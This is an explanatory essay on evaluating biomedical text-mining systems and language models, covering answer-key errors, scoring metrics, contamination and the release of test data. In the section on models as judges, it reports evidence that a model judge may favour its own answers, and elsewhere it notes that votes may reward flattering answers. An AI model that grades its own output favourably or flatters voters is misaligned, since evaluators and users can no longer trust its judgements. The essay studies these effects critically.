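Their method treats each team as a witness of unknown reliability. A team's sensitivity is the probability that it returns a gene that is right, and its specificity is the probability that it leaves out a gene that is wrong. Each gene that at least one team returned for a paper has a probability of being right. If the organisers knew how reliable the teams were, they could work out which genes were right, and if they knew which genes were right, they could work out how reliable the teams were. They know neither, so they estimate the two in turn, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

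1. Give each gene a starting probability equal to the share of teams that returned it.
2. Estimate each team's sensitivity and specificity as if those probabilities were correct. A gene with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.
3. Recalculate each gene's probability from the teams' new figures, using Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

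Step 3 also needs a prior, which is the probability that a gene is right before anyone looks at the votes. Suppose there are three teams, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, and the prior is 0.01. Two teams return a gene and the third does not. The calculation compares how likely that pattern is if the gene is right and if it is wrong:

Right: 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.00147

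Wrong: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000098

Probability of being right: 0.00147 / (0.00147 + 0.000098) = 0.94

If only one team returns the gene, the two figures are 0.00063 and 0.0097, and the probability drops to 0.06. The organisers accepted genes with a probability of at least 0.5, so here the method amounts to a majority vote. The result can differ from a majority vote when the teams differ in accuracy. If the only team to return the gene had a specificity of 0.9999, meaning it almost never returned a wrong gene, the probability would be 0.87 and the organisers would accept the gene.

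The prior matters a great deal. With a prior of 0.5, a single vote from one of the three equal teams would give a probability of 0.87. The organisers first used 0.5 because they had nothing better, then changed to 0.01 after expert annotation showed that only about 1% of the genes the systems returned were right. The 2006 results also suggest that a lone vote deserves little trust. Of the 1,821 human genes that exactly one of the 20 teams returned, 12 were right.

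To choose the papers, the organisers took one run at random from each of the 14 teams and ran the procedure. They calculated each gene's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, and added up the entropies for each paper. They repeated this 100 times and sent the 50 papers with the highest average totals to the experts.

Because the entropies were added up, papers with many genes were more likely to be selected. The selected papers had 33 genes on average, compared with an inferred 18 for the whole set. One paper had 375 genes, which is probably why a single bacterium, *Enterobacter* sp. 638, accounted for 23% of all the genes in the gold standard. The 50 papers were useful for distinguishing between teams, but they were not a representative sample of the literature.

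To infer the answers for all 507 papers, the organisers used each team's best run. The resulting list was the silver standard.

### Testing the silver standard

The 50 expert-annotated papers let the organisers compare the two standards directly. Scores on the silver and gold standards correlated at 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the setting of the official score, TAP-k, which rates a ranked list until errors reach a set limit. The same four teams ranked highest on both standards, though in a different order.

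| Team | Gold, 50 papers | Silver, same 50 papers | Silver, all 507 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.330 (1st) | 0.357 (4th) | 0.459 (2nd) |
| 98 | 0.301 (2nd) | 0.371 (2nd) | 0.409 (4th) |
| 74 | 0.214 (3rd) | 0.389 (1st) | 0.492 (1st) |
| 101 | 0.190 (4th) | 0.359 (3rd) | 0.454 (3rd) |

The scores are for the strictest setting, with k at 5. *Cross-species gene normalization by species inference* (Wei and Kao, 2011) describes GenNorm, the winning system, which Wei and Kao entered as Team 83. Team 74 scored about a third less than GenNorm on the experts' answers but beat it on the inferred ones.

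The gene lists matched much less well than the scores. On the 48 papers in which the experts had found any genes, they listed 1,667 and the silver standard had 1,813. Only 528 were on both lists, which gives an F-measure of 30%. These were the papers on which the systems disagreed most, so they were the hardest test of the method. The silver standard did better in a second check, which used the genes that indexers at the National Library of Medicine had since listed as the most important in 120 of the 507 papers. It contained 135 of those 179 genes, or 75%.

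Lu and colleagues concluded that the silver standard was as effective as the gold standard at detecting good team performance. That is fair if it means separating strong teams from weak ones, since gold scores ran from 0.03 to 0.33 and even a poor answer key will roughly sort teams over a range that wide. It is too generous if the aim is to name a winner, although the gold standard could not do that with confidence either, because the difference between its top two teams was not statistically significant.

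Lu and colleagues also raise the objection that the method favours conformity. A team does well on the silver standard by agreeing with the other teams, so a system loses points for right answers that no other system finds. In 2006, there were 12 human genes that only one team got right. Seven of them came from teams in the bottom half of the ranking, and a vote would have rejected all 12.

They reply that the method depends on the teams' errors being independent, and that originality in itself does no harm. A better system is right more often, so if errors are independent, it will agree with each of the other systems more than they agree with one another. It will therefore rank higher, even though it loses a few points for answers that only it finds. They concede that errors are seldom strictly independent, but say that they are often close enough, and point out that other methods built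 on the same assumption work well in practice.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the extent that the teams were independent, and there is reason to doubt that they were. Several used the same public programs to find gene names, and there seems to have been only one public program for recognising species, which was the hardest part of the task. Teams that share a component share its mistakes, and the algorithm counts each repeated mistake as independent evidence. Lu and colleagues themselves advise against training new systems on the silver standard.

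### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks have wrong answers too, usually called label errors. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's answers after release and often build new benchmarks from old ones, copying the errors along with the questions.

Audits have found error rates from under 1% to about 30%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an average of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets, and an estimate by Gema and colleagues (2025) of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The Jais developers also audited the Arabic benchmarks they used. They reviewed every question that at least one strong model had got wrong, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge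 to 18.2% in a medical one. Translated benchmarks were especially prone to errors, because a translation can change which answer is correct.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, may be worse. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

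The way such exams select questions probably contributes. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models failed, and a model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the draft questions have a wrong answer and that models fail 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the filter keeps 97 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 24%.

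One remedy is to require more work from the question writers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions, each answered correctly by at most three of five models. Every contributor had to write out a full solution, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw during the evaluation. Writing the solutions exposed mistakes in several official answers. After the workshop, the contributors also rechecked the questions that no model had solved, where most errors remain after filtering for difficulty.

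Errors in the answer key lower every model's score, but they change the ranking only when models are close together or when the errors favor one of them. In the most affected MMLU subjects, correcting the errors changes the ranking. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence, where the leading systems are within a point of one another and the few percent of wrong answers in the key therefore decide their order.

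Some of a strong model's remaining errors may also be faults in the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit in which experts sorted apparent mistakes into three kinds: the model was wrong, the scoring program did not recognise a correct answer (for instance, a formula written in an equivalent form), or the question or its official answer was defective. The original scores had hidden that the leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated, and so could reveal little more about the best models. This became clear only after the re-grading.

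### Models as annotators and judges

BioCreative's method of checking the key against the submissions works better with current models. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 69 questions in dispute between the models and the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong in 63 of them, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. In 2006, experts changed the key in only about a quarter of the cases they re-examined, though they had set a lower bar for a dispute. The 63 errors are just over 1% of the questions, which is a minimum because the method misses any wrong answer in the key that the models also give.

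Land uses a method closer to the one from 2010, item response theory, which was developed for school and psychological tests. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question stands out when strong models miss it and weak ones get it "right". Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of those it did not flag.

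Models can disagree considerably about whether a flagged item is mislabeled. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined 450 flagged pairs and judged 191 to be mislabeled. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. An audit using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would therefore have reported about five times as many errors as one that required all three models to agree.

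Many benchmarks also use a model to judge free-form answers, as the Gene Ontology curators did. This removes most of the cost, and the judge's mistakes may do limited damage to a ranking. *KnowVis* (2026) reports a test of image generators in which the developers corrected their model judge's mistakes for five systems and ranked the systems again. No system moved more than one place. Five systems leave little room to move, though, and the developers do not claim that the mistakes are negligible across the whole benchmark.

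The conformity objection applies more strongly to panels of models than it did to the teams of 2010. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share a misconception that looks exactly like a consensus. For this reason, models could only propose corrections to the word-meaning test, and independent experts decided each case under a rule fixed beforehand, regardless of how the models had voted.

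Experts also need to check some of the questions that no model disputed. Suppose that a method as good as Land's flags 500 questions in a benchmark of 10,000. About 405 of them will be faulty, but so will 285 (3%) of the other 9,500. An operator who checks only the flagged questions would miss about four in ten of the faulty ones, and could find that out only by checking a random sample of the rest.

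## Choosing the score

Even after settling the answer key, an organiser has to decide how closely an answer must match it, how to combine results from many texts, and whether the order of the answers matters. Teams tune their systems to these rules, so they affect what the systems do as well as which one ranks first.

### Near misses

In the gene mention task, the text a program marked had to match the answer key exactly. Biologists may accept either "Cacna1f" or "Cacna1f gene", so the organisers listed acceptable alternatives for many names and gave full credit for matching any of them.

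Without such a list, a near miss lowers the score more than no answer. Suppose the key contains ten names. One program finds all ten but includes an extra word in two of them, so eight of its ten answers are right and its F-measure is 0.80. Another program gets the same eight right and returns nothing for the other two. Its precision is 1.00, its recall is 0.80 and its F-measure is 0.89. A curator might well prefer the first program, but it scores lower because each bad boundary counts as both a wrong answer and a missed name.

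Vocabularies that run from general to specific cause a similar problem. In the second edition, teams had to name the experimental method behind each protein interaction from a standard list, in which "anti tag coimmunoprecipitation", for instance, is a kind of "coimmunoprecipitation". Only two teams entered. The best score was 48% when only the exact term counted and 65% when the parent term counted too. A database that records the exact term needs the first figure, while the second is more useful to someone who only wants to know roughly what kind of experiment a paper describes.

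If a score gives credit for broader terms, a program can collect that credit by always answering vaguely. The organisers of the 2010 method task limited this by removing terms that database curators considered too general to be useful, which left 115 terms.

More recently, *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages* treated Loeys-Dietz syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and any of its six genetic subforms as the same answer. That is reasonable for testing whether a model recognises a disease from a case description, but too lenient for testing whether it can identify the gene responsible.

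### Averaging over answers or over papers

Most tests cover many documents, and there are two common ways to combine the results. A micro-average is a single score calculated from all the answers pooled together, so every answer has equal weight. A macro-average is the mean of the scores for each document, which gives every document equal weight.

Suppose one paper mentions 90 genes and another mentions 10. A program finds 81 in the first and one in the second. Its micro-averaged recall is 82/100 = 0.82, but its macro-averaged recall is (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50. In BioCreative's third edition, a single paper contained 375 of the 1,667 genes in the gold standard, so it would account for 22% of a micro-averaged recall but only 2% of a macro-average over the 50 papers. The macro-average is closer to the experience of a curator who opens one paper at a time, while the micro-average suits someone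 who wants as many correct records as possible from the whole collection.

Macro-averaging can also produce figures that look wrong. Krallinger and colleagues report that the best system for interacting protein pairs in 2006 had a precision of 0.39, a recall of 0.31 and an F-measure of 0.29, lower than either. Putting the first two numbers into the usual formula gives 0.35. The organisers probably calculated an F-measure for each paper and averaged those. If a program has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 on one paper, and the reverse on another, its average precision and recall are both 0.6, but its F-measure is 0.33 on each paper and so also on average. Organisers should state which calculation they used, because readers cannot work it out from the three numbers.

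### When most of the answers are "no"

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the 2010 abstract-selection task, only 910 of the 6,000 test abstracts were relevant, so a program that rejected every abstract would have been 85% accurate. *The Protein-Protein Interaction tasks of BioCreative III* (Krallinger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2011) reports that the best run was 89% accurate, only four points higher.

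They also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they considered the most stable of their measures on unbalanced data. It uses all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of relevant abstracts accepted, TN the number of irrelevant ones rejected, FP the number of irrelevant ones accepted, and FN the number of relevant ones rejected. A perfect program scores 1, one that guesses at random scores about 0, and one that rejects everything scores 0 by convention. The best run scored 0.55. A program that accepted only 546 of the 910 relevant abstracts, along with 310 irrelevant ones, would get about that score and 89% accuracy.

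The F-measure has a similar problem when a few answers are very common. In the 2010 method task, four of the 115 methods made up about half of the annotations, and each test paper had 2.4 methods on average. A program that returned those four methods for every paper would find about 1.2 right answers per paper. Its precision would be about 0.30, its recall 0.50 and its F-measure 0.37. The best F-measure in the task was 0.55. A score table is easier to interpret if it includes such a baseline, which an organiser can calculate in minutes.

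### Scoring a ranked list

Precision, recall and F-measure ignore the order of the answers, but a curator reading a list of suggested genes starts at the top. Order became more important in 2010, when teams moved to full papers and their lists grew. Lu and colleagues decided against the simple solution of calculating the F-measure for a fixed number of top answers, because papers differ widely in how many genes they mention and no single number would suit them all.

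In 2009, BioCreative II.5 used the area under the interpolated precision–recall curve. The scorer goes down a system's ranked list of answers and, at each right answer, notes the precision and recall so far. Interpolation then replaces each precision with the highest precision at that point or any later one. The area is the sum of these precisions, each multiplied by the increase in recall at that point.

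Take a paper with four true genes and a system that returns three answers, of which the first is right, the second wrong and the third right. Precision is 1 at the first right answer and 2/3 at the second, and each adds 0.25 to recall:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.42

If the system then adds 16 wrong genes and a right one in 20th place, the precision there is 3/20, so the score rises by 0.25 × 0.15, from 0.42 to 0.45, although no curator would read 16 wrong suggestions to find one more gene. If the 20th answer had also been wrong, the score would have stayed at 0.42. Adding guesses to the end of a list could raise the score but never lower it, so teams had an incentive to submit long lists.

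Because curators usually stop after about five errors, the organisers of the 2010 gene task adopted threshold average precision, or TAP-k, which Carroll and colleagues had proposed that year. The k is the number of errors a reader will tolerate. The calculation works as follows:

1. The system gives every gene a confidence score, and the scorer ranks each paper's genes by it.
2. The scorer sets one cut-off for all the papers, at the highest confidence score for which the median number of wrong genes per paper is k.
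3. For each paper, the scorer adds up the precision at every right gene above the cut-off, then adds the precision at the cut-off itself.
4. It divides the total by the number of true genes plus one, and averages the results over all the papers.

For one paper, this gives:

score = (sum of precisions at right answers + precision at the cut-off) / (number of true genes + 1)

In the example, the short list (right, wrong, right) scores (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/5 = 0.47. The two missing genes lower the score because they still count in the denominator. If this paper were typical, setting k to 5 would cut the long list at its fifth error, which is the seventh answer. Precision there is 2/7, so the list would score (1 + 2/3 + 2/7)/5 = 0.39, and the gene in 20th place would no longer count.

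| List returned for a paper with four true genes | Area under the curve | TAP-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, right | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Right, wrong, right, 16 wrong, right | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The two measures therefore rank these lists in opposite order. The extra term at the cut-off penalises wrong answers added after the last right one, which would otherwise not lower a system's score.

Because TAP-k applies one cut-off to all papers, it also rewards a system whose confidence scores are comparable across papers. A system that is overconfident about papers with many genes will reach its error limit there, and the cut-off will then remove correct answers from other papers. This matters in practice because a curator would probably set one threshold in the software and leave it there.

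Lu and colleagues calculated the score with k at 5, 10 and 20, because curators differ in patience. The best scores on the gold standard were 0.330, 0.354 and 0.354, so the choice of k made little difference to the best score. It made more difference when all the teams' results were combined, which beat the best single team by 12% at k = 5 and by 27% at k = 20. Combining systems seems to have helped mostly with genes further down the list, which an impatient curator would not reach.

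The organisers of the other 2010 tasks kept the area under the curve, alongside the Matthews coefficient and the F-measure. The area under the curve is easier to defend for selecting papers, because curators who want every relevant paper will eventually read far down the list, so a relevant paper in 500th place still has some value. Krallinger and colleagues also recorded how long people took to classify each abstract. They estimated that with the ranked lists a curator could find half of the relevant abstracts in less than a quarter of the time needed without ranking. Prospective users can understand that figure without knowing what an area under a curve is.

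### MedHopQA and the cost of the wrong wording

The scorer for MedHopQA, the 2025 question-answering track, had to handle free text from language models. Teams received questions such as which autoimmune disease is associated with chronic hives and can lead to dry mouth and dry eyes (Sjögren's syndrome). They had to answer each in at most three words, and could add a longer answer explaining the reasoning.

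The organisers scored the short answers in two ways. The first, exact match, required an answer to be the same as the key or a listed synonym, ignoring differences in capitalisation and punctuation. The synonyms came from standard databases of diseases, genes and species, according to *MedHopQA* (2026), the paper on the finished benchmark. The second measure was meant to give credit for the right concept in different words. It used *MedCPT*, a model trained on which articles people clicked after searching PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

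| | Exact match | Concept score (MedCPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 87.30% | 89.30% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 60.20% | 67.40% |
| Difference | 27.1 points | 21.9 points |

These figures come from *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX*. The best systems looked up information in Wikipedia or on the web, while the baseline, GPT-4o, answered without looking anything up. If the concept score is a fair guide to whether answers are correct, about five points of the best system's 27-point lead on exact match came from wording. This estimate is rough because the concept score is sometimes wrong too.

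Wording lowered the scores of some weaker systems far more. *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1* (Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi, 2025) describes a small open model, Llama 3 8B, that the team had trained further on medical questions. Where the answer key had "Chromosome 2", the model might produce "2", "Chr.2", "2 chromosome" or "Chromosome 2p13", all of which counted as wrong. It also tended to repeat the question or add an explanation. Its best official run got about 20% on exact match, and two other versions got zero. After the team changed the prompt and added a step to clean up the answers, the model reached 49% in an unofficial test, which would have moved the team from last place among the 13 to eighth.

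Format alone does not seem to explain the gain of nearly 30 points in exact match. The best official run had a concept score of only 31%, well below the 49% exact match later reached with the new prompt. If the new prompt had changed only the wording of the answers, the official run's concept score should already have been at least 49%. The new prompt may also have produced better answers, or the concept score may have penalised long-winded ones.

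Some errors are hard to classify as wording or knowledge. Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026), in *MedHopper*, examined the mistakes of their own system, which scored 55%. One question asked for the process that forms new blood cells, and the accepted answer was "haematopoiesis". Their system answered "leukopoiesis", which they call a near-synonym, but leukopoiesis is the formation of white blood cells only, so the scorer was right to reject it. For a question about a gene's chromosome, the accepted answer was the exact region, "Chromosome 1q42.1-q43", whereas Abdel-Salam and colleagues lost points for giving a region when the key had only the chromosome. A team cannot know which level of detail the key uses unless the question specifies it.

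The synonym list also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Jung, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*. The organisers have not published their synonyms, so the team calculated its own score using plain exact match and got 84%, compared with the official 87.3%. If both figures are for the same run, the synonyms added about three points. The runner-up's paper, *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2026), also reports 84%, but this is its official score. A reader comparing the two 84% figures would see a tie, although the winner led by 3.5 points in the organisers' table.

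Publishing the synonyms would give away the answers. An organiser could still publish the scoring program with the synonyms for the practice questions, and state the required form in each question, for example "give the chromosome number only". Reporting both scores also helps, because a developer who sees a large gap between them knows to fix the output format first.

### Multiple choice and word overlap

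Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem, which is one reason so many language-model benchmarks use them. A program can score them instantly, and nobody has to decide whether "Chr.2" is an acceptable answer. But a model can sometimes get the right answer by ruling out the others, which is partly why MedHopQA uses open answers.

Guessing also shrinks the differences between models' scores. Suppose a test has four options per question and a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. If it guesses the rest at random, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. If it can always rule out two of the wrong options, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. A second model that can answer 80% without guessing, and can also rule out two wrong options on the rest, scores 90%. The 20-point gap in questions answered without guessing becomes a 10-point gap in the table.

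Exact match doesn't work for answers longer than a few words, so organisers have often counted shared words instead. One common method calculates precision and recall on the words in the system's answer and the answer key, so it gives "heart attack" no credit when the key has "myocardial infarction". To reduce this problem, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* links medical terms to a database that groups synonyms from many medical vocabularies.

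Synonym lists do not help when a wrong answer scores too high. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" share six words, so their word-overlap F-measure is 12/13, or 0.92, although one of the answers could do serious harm. ROUGE, a family of measures based on shared words and phrases, has similar weaknesses. BioASQ's *Participants Area* warns teams that "good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores". Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues say in *MORQA* that ROUGE and two other standard measures often fail to separate good medical answers from one another when a question has several valid ones.

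### Models as judges

Because of these problems, many benchmarks now use a language model to grade answers. A model can recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing and take account of the word "not". Its grades can also depend on factors unrelated to the quality of the answers, and organisers can test for some of these.

The effect of answer order is the easiest to test. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. It gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, and otherwise usually favoured whichever answer came first. Newer models may do better, and an organiser can remove most of the effect by having each pair judged in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

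A judge may also favour its own writing. Jung and colleagues tested this with the MedHopQA system, which produced three candidate answers by different search methods and then had a judge model choose one or write its own. When Gemini 3 Pro produced all three candidates, the system reached 87% on exact match with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 84% with Gemini as the judge. Gemini relied heavily on the candidate from the web search, and the team concluded that it was favouring its own work.

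Their experiment does not quite establish that Gemini favours its own writing, because all three candidates it chose from were Gemini's. The team also ran a fairer comparison, in which only the web-search candidate came from Gemini and GPT-5.2 wrote the others. The answers scored 85% when Gemini chose, compared with 86% when GPT-5.2 or o3, an older OpenAI model, did. Those two also leaned towards the web-search answers, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of favouritism. There is stronger evidence that letting Gemini choose among the three made the answers worse, since one of its candidates alone scored 87%.

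An organiser can take precautions without settling the cause. The simplest is to use judges from at least two developers and check whether each ranks its own developer's models higher than the other judges do. Experts should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, as they would to find errors in an answer key.

### Ranking by votes

The other common way to score open-ended answers is to let the public choose. On LMArena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, in which the difference between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

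probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%, which is close to a coin toss. Neighbouring models in such tables are often only a few points apart.

Votes have an advantage over most benchmarks because people ask what they want to know. No organiser has to guess which tasks matter or write an answer key, and models don't have to follow a required format. But people usually ask because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a confident mistake. They may judge by length, layout or friendliness instead.

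In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but the public one evidently lacked most of what people had voted for.

LMArena responded to such concerns with a "style control" setting, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and adjusts the ratings. This corrects only for features that a program can count. A flattering tone is harder to detect, and a wrong fact in a well-written answer is harder still unless the reader knows the subject. An operator who wants to use public votes to assess medical answers could ask clinicians to judge a sample of the same answer pairs and publish how often they agree with the voters.

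## Releasing the data and keeping the test hidden

A score means little if a team has seen the answers beforehand. For most of BioCreative's history, the organisers could prevent this by keeping one file private until the deadline. Language models make this harder to prevent because their developers train them on much of the public web and may unknowingly include a test or its source documents.

### The order of release

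The chemical-names track of 2013 followed the usual order. According to *CHEMDNER*, the paper on the track, the organisers first released the annotation guidelines and a small annotated sample. They then released training abstracts with answers, followed by a development set, also with answers, on which teams could check and adjust their programs. Finally, registered teams received the test abstracts without answers and had a short time to return their predictions and a description of their system.

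Teams also need to know the rules behind the answers. According to *Web services-based text-mining demonstrates broad impacts for interoperability and process simplification*, the training package for the toxicology database's track in the same edition included 1,112 curated articles, a summary of the curators' rules, the database's full vocabularies with synonyms, and sample requests and responses. These materials don't reveal the test, and with them teams lose fewer points by misunderstanding the task.

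The short test window discourages teams from answering by hand, and organisers have often made this harder by adding decoys, texts that do not count towards the score. The chemical-names organisers annotated 3,000 test abstracts, according to *tmChem*, but *CheNER* reports that the test release contained more than 20,000, so about 17,000 were probably decoys. At three minutes per abstract, a specialist would need more than 1,000 hours to annotate them all. The organisers of the chemical–protein track in the sixth edition also added decoys. *Chemical–gene relation extraction using recursive neural network* reports that their test file contained 3,399 abstracts including decoys, compared with 1,020 for training.

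BioASQ also releases its test in stages. Teams in its main question-answering task first receive only the questions, and must find relevant papers and passages and write answers. The organisers then release the papers and passages their experts chose, and teams answer again. If the experts' choices came out first, nobody could test how well the systems search.

After the deadline, the organisers usually publish the answers. Anyone who registers can download the whole chemical-names corpus, and the 400 test abstracts from the eighth edition's BioRED track, on relations between biomedical entities, are now part of a public set of 1,000. When organisers hold the answers back, later researchers have to find another way to test their systems. *Integrating heterogeneous knowledge graphs into drug–drug interaction extraction from the literature* reports scores on the development set of the 2021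 drug–protein track, because the test answers were not available to its researchers. Those scores are not comparable with the official table.

### Holding part of the data in reserve

The gene mention data lasted for two editions because the annotators had prepared more than the first edition needed. *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition* reports that the organisers divided the 20,000 annotated sentences into four sets of 5,000. In the first edition, teams trained on two sets and were tested on a third. In the second, those three sets became the training data and the fourth, which no team had seen, became the test.

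The organisers also made the four sets alike. A program had rated documents by how likely they were to contain gene names, and each set had equal numbers of sentences from high-rated and low-rated documents. The best F-measure rose from 0.836 in the first edition to 0.872 in the second. The mix of sentences does not distort this comparison, but corrections to the annotations between the editions make it less clear.

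A reserve of annotated sentences takes little extra work, since the experts do all the annotation at once, but it runs out after a few editions and gets older in the meantime. It also hides only the annotations, because the sentences came from published abstracts. That was enough for a task in which programs had to learn where the annotators would mark a name, but it would not be enough for questions whose answers are in the published text.

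Experts can also leak answers through their normal work. The curators who prepared the gene-function test in the first edition worked for a public database, which would ordinarily have published their findings. Camon and colleagues therefore chose proteins with no earlier manual annotations and used a separate tool that kept the new annotations from being released. The curators had also linked the same findings to similar proteins in 37 other mammals, and these links had to be considered too because a team could have used them to infer the human answers.

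### New papers and new questions

For the BioRED track, Islamaj and colleagues chose 400 recently published articles, partly to imitate the stream of new papers that a real system would have to process. They also ran their own baseline system on the old and new tests. The table shows its F-measures, in percent, for finding relations between genes, diseases and other entities when it was given their names.

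| What the system had to get right | Old test, 100 abstracts | New test, 400 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Which entities are related | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| That, and the type of relation | 58.2 | 51.9 |
| That, and whether the finding is new | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| All of these | 48.3 | 38.9 |

The new test was harder even though the system had 600 training abstracts for it and only 500 for the old one. Islamaj and colleagues had expected a difference because the new articles mention entities that the training data lack. The new entities are probably only part of the reason, since the system found related pairs almost as well as before and lost most of its points on the type and novelty of the relations. The old test abstracts came from the same earlier collections as the training data, so the old score may also have been too high.

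Using newly annotated papers protects a test well at first, because nobody can have trained on the annotations before they existed. But annotation is expensive, and the protection ends when the organisers publish the answers.

BioASQ has new questions written every year. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* describes 280 new test questions, which teams received in four batches, two weeks apart, and 5,729 questions from earlier editions for training. A leak would spoil only one batch, and a team whose software fails in one can repair it for the next. But each batch is small. The third had 60 questions, only 11 of them yes-or-no, so a single question changed a system's yes-or-no accuracy by nine points. A model may also have already read the answer to a new question.

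BioASQ's Synergy task avoids this problem by using questions about topics that are still developing. Experts pose the questions without knowing whether a definite answer exists yet, and over four rounds they judge the evidence that systems find in newly added papers. A model can't have memorised an answer that researchers haven't reached. However, experts have to assess results in every round, and the 2026 task had only 66 questions.

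### Decoys and their limits

For MedHopQA in 2025, the organisers released 45 practice questions and then 10,000 more, of which only 1,000 counted toward the score. They kept the answers private. A developer who wanted to train a model on the test would have to find answers to all 10,000 questions, which would take more than 800 hours by hand at five minutes each. But the organisers wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, which practically every language model has been trained on.

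Contamination usually means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, also include other ways a model can obtain the answers, and they classify contamination by the precaution it bypasses.

| Type | What the model has access to | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the questions private |
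| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Check the sources, or ask questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that it is supposed to predict | Ask about events after its training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions built on the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new versions |
| Acquired | The answer, which it finds during the test | Cut off the web and read the logs |

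A private test set prevents only direct contamination. MedHopQA is exposed to derivative contamination, although its two-page questions follow one of the suggested remedies. The baseline model still got about 60% of them right without looking anything up. Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Angulo and colleagues count earlier reading as contamination only when it lets a model score well without the ability the test claims to measure. Reading Wikipedia is a fair way to acquire medical knowledge, but it weakens any claim that the test measures reasoning about unfamiliar material.

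Teams also passed the MedHopQA questions to outside companies. The runner-up system, by Nguyen and colleagues, used three OpenAI models and Google's search service, so OpenAI received the questions and Google received search terms based on them. Neither company received the answers, and the decoys would make it harder to tell which questions counted. Companies often promise business customers not to train on their data, but an organiser cannot check this. A leaderboard operator who tests a hosted model has the same problem.

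Colelough and colleagues avoided this in ClinIQLink by running the teams' packaged systems themselves. But that works only when a team can hand over the whole model, so it excludes the strongest commercial models unless their makers agree to a special arrangement.

### Detecting contamination

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) shows that the methods available for checking whether a model has trained on test questions depend on how much access the investigator has. Someone with the training data can search it for passages that also occur in the test, but this misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can check whether they are suspiciously high for the test questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text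 they have seen. But these signals can be weak in modern models, according to studies reviewed in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), and small changes in wording can change the result.

An investigator who can only query a model has to rely on its behaviour. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. The two best models reconstructed about 26% of the 2,576 questions. The 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points with the options visible and 14.5 points without them.

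Even if the whole 7.4-point gap came from memory, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that recognised 26% of the questions (0.26 × 7.4 = 1.9). The top four models were within 1.5 points of one another, so two points could affect their ranking, but only if some of them had seen more of the test than others.

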